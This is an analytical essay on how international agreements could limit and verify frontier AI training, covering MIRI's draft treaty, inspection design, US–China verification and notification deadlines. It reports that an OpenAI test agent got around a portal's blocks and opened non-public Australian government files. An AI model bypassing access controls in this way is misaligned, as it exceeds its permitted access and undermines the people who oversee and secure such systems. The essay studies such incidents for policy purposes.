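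### How would the proposals enforce a limit?

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. One version is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for a 2025 book about that danger. It would create an international agency and set these rules:

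| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports it beforehand with all the training code; the agency may refuse, monitor or pause it |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Banned, unless the agency's Executive Council grants an exception by a two-thirds vote |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

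If the agency can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, so the operator bears the consequences of the uncertainty. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have often had to report only that they could not reach a conclusion.

The limits are so strict that nobody could train another model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, though people could keep using both. MIRI's second version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B.

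A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half capacity, it would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small clusters outside the monitored facilities could not quickly break the main limit on their own. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now could match a run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. This is why both versions also ban research that would make AI training more efficient.

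**Disputes.** Any party can raise a concern about another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can investigate and order a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which the state must open within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

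The two versions differ on who can stop an inspection. In the website version, the Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve an inspection without any member having a veto. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council starts with only the United States and China and approves inspections by consensus. The clause makes no exception for a Council member whose own site is under suspicion, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. That would probably make the agreement easier to sign, but it gives up the main advantage of challenge inspections in the two countries that matter most.

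**Protective actions.** As a last resort, a party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy a data centre by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, so each government would decide for itself whether its evidence justified an attack.

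The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would accept it against a training run that might eventually produce a dangerous system. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, and a country that never joined the agreement would not have consented to its terms. The drafters acknowledge they are "not well-versed in international law" and call the text illustrative.

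A threat to bomb a data centre might be credible against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start a nuclear war. MIRI argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as dangerous. A government that agreed might accept the risk of war, but one that considered the danger from superintelligence speculative almost certainly wouldn't.

Disabling chips remotely would be less violent. Scher and colleagues include this among the possible verification methods, and it would let the Council switch off chips whose use it couldn't verify. But someone could abuse or hack such a switch, and Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement.

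Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would allow training above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, its security and the company's management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network has no such power, and China is not a member.

A pause order would be based on what auditors find, so it could spare a large model that turned out to be safe. But it would depend on immature tests, and governments would still have to make their companies obey. The threshold is also unsettled, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

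**Relying on reputation.** In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a compute limit agreed by China and the NATO countries. He assumes that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips and would face only minor material penalties for a violation, so their main reason to comply is to protect their reputation. He describes this as the pessimistic case and hopes for something stronger.

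The assumption seems realistic for the United States and China, because other governments could do little to penalize either one. But reputation deters a violation only if others discover it, so a treaty that relies on reputation needs good verification even more than one with heavy penalties does. Finke adds that reputation is most valuable when states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and he considers it uncertain whether they will.

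Finke and MIRI also disagree about the terms for leaving. The version on MIRI's website requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or destroy its covered chips, and the state can still be the target of protective actions afterwards. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. He has in mind a member that needs to respond when an outsider catches up, while MIRI wants to stop a member from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving. Finke's terms would probably attract more members, but they would protect the states that stayed less than MIRI's would.

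**Verification without enforcement.** Scher and Thiergart explicitly exclude enforcement from their report. Baker and colleagues focus on whether states can verify technical rules, though they also discuss safeguards against abuse. This focus is reasonable, but it leaves research on detecting violations more developed than research on responding to them. Being able to verify compliance also doesn't give a body the power to enforce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA depends on states' consent and has no enforcement authority, and expects an "IAEA for AI" to face the same limits.

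### Could inspectors cope with a technology like AI?

One objection is that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same equipment serves peaceful and dangerous purposes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast a cluster of AI chips, which can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, with sarin, which has no civilian use. But chemical inspectors already deal with dual-use materials such as phosgene. The bigger difference is what inspectors can measure. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they could use radiation measurements to tell banned SS-20 missiles from SS-25s, which looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm.

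Baker and colleagues respond by having inspectors check technical rules, such as how much compute a developer used or whether it ran a required test. This works as long as the rules correspond to the actual danger, a question they leave to other research. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

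AI also changes faster than treaties do. The 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A single invention can also make a threshold outdated. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing operations needed for a given result by a factor of about seven.

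The usual answer is to let officials update the numbers without a new treaty. In the version on MIRI's website, the agency's director-general could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This would be fast enough, but states would be giving one official the power to halt projects worth billions of dollars, even if only for a month.

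Inspections could also leak secrets. Unlike a nuclear plant, a model's weights could be copied and stolen within hours. Most of the proposed equipment would report only whether a rule had been kept, without showing inspectors the model or data. Once it works, it could protect commercial secrets fairly well.

Military and intelligence sites would be harder to inspect. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that major powers may find intrusive inspection of such sites politically unacceptable, although it regards the US–Soviet START treaties on nuclear weapons as a partial precedent. MIRI would let inspectors rely more on automated checks and less on physical access at sensitive sites. That would give a cheating government a good reason to move its project to a military base, so the automated checks would need to be at least as reliable as the visits they replaced.

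AI inspectors would be expensive. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 300 specialists $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, more than the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. That is much less than the cost of one large data centre, so governments could afford it or charge the companies. Recruitment may be the harder problem, because the best candidates would probably have worked for the companies they were inspecting and might hope to return. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits service to seven years, but an AI agency could choose not to copy that rule.

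### Can the United States verify Chinese compliance?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, rejected the idea in September 2026. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with Cold War nuclear weapons and said that China had already refused to slow down. Before the Beijing summit in May, he had been a little more open, telling Fox Business that talks with China were worthwhile but would probably achieve only limited results.

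Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts China's intentions as well as the technology. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

Sacks is largely right about a training limit that took effect tomorrow. Harack and colleagues also conclude that states can't yet verify rules for computing in data centres. Even if China admitted inspectors to every declared site, the United States would still need to be confident that China had no hidden ones. China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so sales records from American companies would cover only part of its supply.

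His argument is weaker if it is meant to hold permanently. The United States didn't trust the Soviet Union either. For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders refused to allow American inspectors into their missile plants, and the two sides relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence. The arrangement at Votkinsk became possible only after verification methods improved and Moscow changed its policy. Harack and colleagues expect a few years of serious work to improve methods for data centres similarly, though that is a forecast, and Beijing would still have to change its policy.

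Verification can be useful without being complete, though Sacks also treats it as all or nothing. Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of enough material to make a bomb, not for every missing gram. An AI inspectorate would likewise need to catch only violations large enough to matter, early enough for other governments to respond. States can already check some promises, such as sharing knowledge of AI risks, well enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

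China has its own doubts about the United States. The Associated Press quoted a social media account linked to Chinese state media as saying that substantive talks could happen only after Washington had shown that its safety rules worked equally well on American companies. The two governments could start answering such doubts without trusting each other. Each could fund research on verification equipment, test it in its own data centres, and then invite the other side's engineers to try to cheat it.

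## How would each mechanism handle an AI incident or a suspected breach?

After an AI incident, the affected government mainly needs to find out quickly. A government that suspects a breach also needs to stop the activity before it is finished. The first case below happened in 2026. The second is hypothetical but uses real treaty deadlines.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

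In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. It visited the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the model got around the blocks and opened non-public files. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor".

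In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents.

| Event | Date | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
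| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the security weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 29 to report it to the government, 83 days in total. The company attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days because it combines a US date with an Australian one.

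OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had treated the intrusion as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. They wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which helps explain why the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

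Accounts differ on what else the agent did. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said its visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But according to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government's rapid review might settle this, but the government has published only the review's 18 recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

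### What would each mechanism have changed?

**A duty to notify.** OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The table assumes that a law had required notice, with a deadline running from 12 August, by which date OpenAI had certainly recorded the incident. The deadlines come from existing rules, which would not necessarily have covered this incident.

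| Deadline | Borrowed from | Notice due | Days earlier than the real email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, for imminent danger to life | 13 August | 28 |
| 72 hours | New York | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | EU code of practice, for cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days | California, for other critical incidents | 27 August | 14 |

Even the shortest reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, but better monitoring could have. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. If the same monitoring had worked as well in June, Australia could have known by 21 June. A deadline that starts only at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look very hard, so a duty to notify needs to come with a duty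 to monitor.

Australia can impose both duties on companies itself. On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory reporting and a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review had asked the government only to "consider" time-bound reporting. It also suggested protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

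An Australian law would be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff, customers or assets in Australia. An international agreement could reach that developer through its home government, which would have to collect the report and pass it on. In this case the United States would have had that duty, and it would first have had to require such reports from its own companies. Each stage would need its own deadline and a named recipient, or a report could be delayed for days in Washington and again in Canberra.

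Australia could not have used a clarification request to ask about an intrusion it didn't know about. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news report, says that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified the government. OpenAI had already recorded the intrusion, but Marles had no reason to raise it.

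If Australia had sent the US government a request on 11 September under a ten-day rule, the reply would have been due on 21 September. The US government would have had to get the answer from OpenAI, which had already offered Australia a briefing and evidence. A request would have been more useful for finding out whether other American developers' agents had done the same thing. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusion in Australia, but Australia had no independent confirmation of this.

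The hearing served some of the purposes of a **consultation**, although Altman declined to attend. Kwon made voluntary promises to give immediate notice of future breaches, review agents' tests going back to November 2025 and increase monitoring during training. American and Australian officials could meet regularly, with engineers present, to check whether OpenAI had kept these promises, though that would help more with the next incident than with this one.

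**A standing safeguard.** Inspectors who only counted training compute would probably have missed the intrusion, because an agent doesn't need unusual amounts of compute to open a file. A system that sent alarms about agents' online activity to an outside inspectorate could have caught the intrusion within a day or two, if the alarms worked.

The number of alarms could be a problem. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million set off a false alarm, a billion runs would produce 1,000. Inspectors might find it more practical to audit a developer's own monitoring, as ICAO audits aviation regulators without checking every aircraft. Australia's AI Safety Institute is due to assess models independently, but testing a finished model would not reveal everything it did during training.

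### Does Australia have a claim against the United States?

The American company OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government system, but this probably doesn't count as an act of the United States, because a private company's conduct rarely counts as a state's own. OpenAI was testing its own model for its own purposes, and nothing known about the test suggests that US officials directed it.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* makes a similar point about AI agents, whose actions "are not directly attributable to a state". It adds that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm, while agents may behave unpredictably. Unpredictability is becoming a weaker defence. The June intrusion came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but a government that now lets developers test such agents without precautions could hardly call another intrusion unforeseeable.

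A state can still be responsible for its own failure to control a private company. Under the duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from harming others. A state that takes such steps is not in breach merely because they fail.

Two older cases show what an injured state usually has to prove. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The court did not establish who laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and failed to warn the ships. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. The tribunal required the harm to be serious and shown by clear evidence.

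Australia would have trouble on both points. OpenAI seems to have learned of the intrusion only in August, so US officials almost certainly didn't know in June. Albanese has also described the harm as minor. Australia's best argument would be that the United States should have required developers to monitor their agents and report intrusions. But no treaty sets that standard, and Australia had no such requirement either. Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care over AI agents in their territory. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is binding law or a voluntary norm.

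Australia would also need a court that could hear the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia would need US consent or a treaty that gave the court authority over the dispute. Even if the court found a breach, it might decide that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, as it did in Pulp Mills.

Pursuing the company under Australian law is more promising. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The rapid review suggested an offence that would apply when a model does harm and its developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This resembles due diligence, but it would apply directly to the company, so a prosecutor would not have to link the model's conduct to any government.

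An international agreement could add the missing obligation between governments in one sentence: "Each party shall ensure that its developers notify the affected state within 72 hours of discovering an intrusion." If OpenAI then missed the deadline, the United States would have breached the agreement, whether or not it controlled the test.

### A suspected training run above an agreed limit

Suppose state A suspects a company in state B of training a model above a limit both states have accepted. The example rests on these assumptions:

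- The agreement limits each training run to 10²⁵ FLOP, and each state must ensure that its companies comply.
- The company is aiming for 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit, using 30,000 H100 chips at half capacity.
- An informant tips off A on day 14 of the run, and A starts a procedure that day.
- The agreement has copied one existing procedure, and each step takes all the time allowed. Where a procedure has no fixed deadline, the example uses the duration of a real case.
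- Challenge inspectors need three days to travel.

At that speed, the run takes 78 days and crosses the limit on day 8. That total is realistic for a large run. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 H100s, which also works out to about 78 days.

| Procedure | Time needed | Ends on day | Before the run ends? | What A has by then |
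|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document request | 48 hours | 16 | Yes | An answer, or proof of silence |
| Chemical weapons clarification request | 10 days | 24 | Yes | B's own account |
| Court order at the speed of MOX Plant | 24 days | 38 | Yes | Interim measures, if the court has jurisdiction |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 42 days | 56 | Yes | The inspectors' report |
| Chemical weapons clarification through the Executive Council | 60 days | 74 | Barely | The right to seek a special session |
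| Biological weapons meeting at the speed of 2022 | 72 days | 86 | No | No finding without B's agreement |
| US–Mexico labour procedure, before a panel | 85 days | 99 | No | The right to request a panel |
| Montreal Protocol complaint | About 180 days | 194 | No | A file before the Implementation Committee |
| WTO consultations and panel | About 240 days | 254 | No | A ruling that B may be able to appeal |

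The 42 days for the challenge inspection include eight and a half days before inspectors enter the site and 30 days for the report. The WTO figure is 60 days of consultations plus the six months a panel normally has, and excludes any delay in setting up the panel.

Only the challenge inspection both finishes in time and provides A with new evidence from inside B. But the inspectors don't decide whether B is in breach, and the states that make that decision may need longer than the 22 days left. For example, after investigators blamed Syria in 2020 for chemical attacks, the Executive Council gave it 90 days just to correct its declaration. A court could order a pause sooner, but the tribunal in MOX Plant refused to suspend the plant's authorisation.

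A procedure ends before the run does only if:

day of first suspicion + length of procedure < length of run

The report from a challenge inspection would arrive during the run only if A became suspicious before day 36 (78 − 42 = 36). If an informant waited until day 40, the report would arrive after the run had ended, although inspectors could still enter the site.

The number of chips matters just as much. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 234 days, and every procedure in the table except the WTO's would end before the run did. With 100,000 chips, it would take 23 days. The 48-hour answer would still arrive in time, but the ten-day answer would come just after the run had finished. Challenge inspectors would reach the site with less than a day left.

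Ending before day 78 may also be too late, because by day 56, when the inspectors report, the company has done 72% of the training and has a partly trained model that may already be useful. A penalty on new chips wouldn't stop the run, because the company already has the chips it needs. A would need the right to have the run paused during the inspection, and B would have to comply.

A standing safeguard could start without an informant. Suppose inspectors check the computing records of declared data centres every 30 days, in line with the one-month detection goal for separated plutonium, and correctly identify the run at the first check, on day 30. A ten-day deadline for B's explanation would then end on day 40. Even if the inspectors could order an immediate halt, as one treaty proposal allows when chip use can't be verified, the company would already have used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four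 times the limit.

Inspectors would have to check at least once a week, or monitor the chips continuously, to catch the run before it crossed the limit. Neither method would reveal a run in a data centre that B had not declared, so A would still depend on the informant to learn of one.
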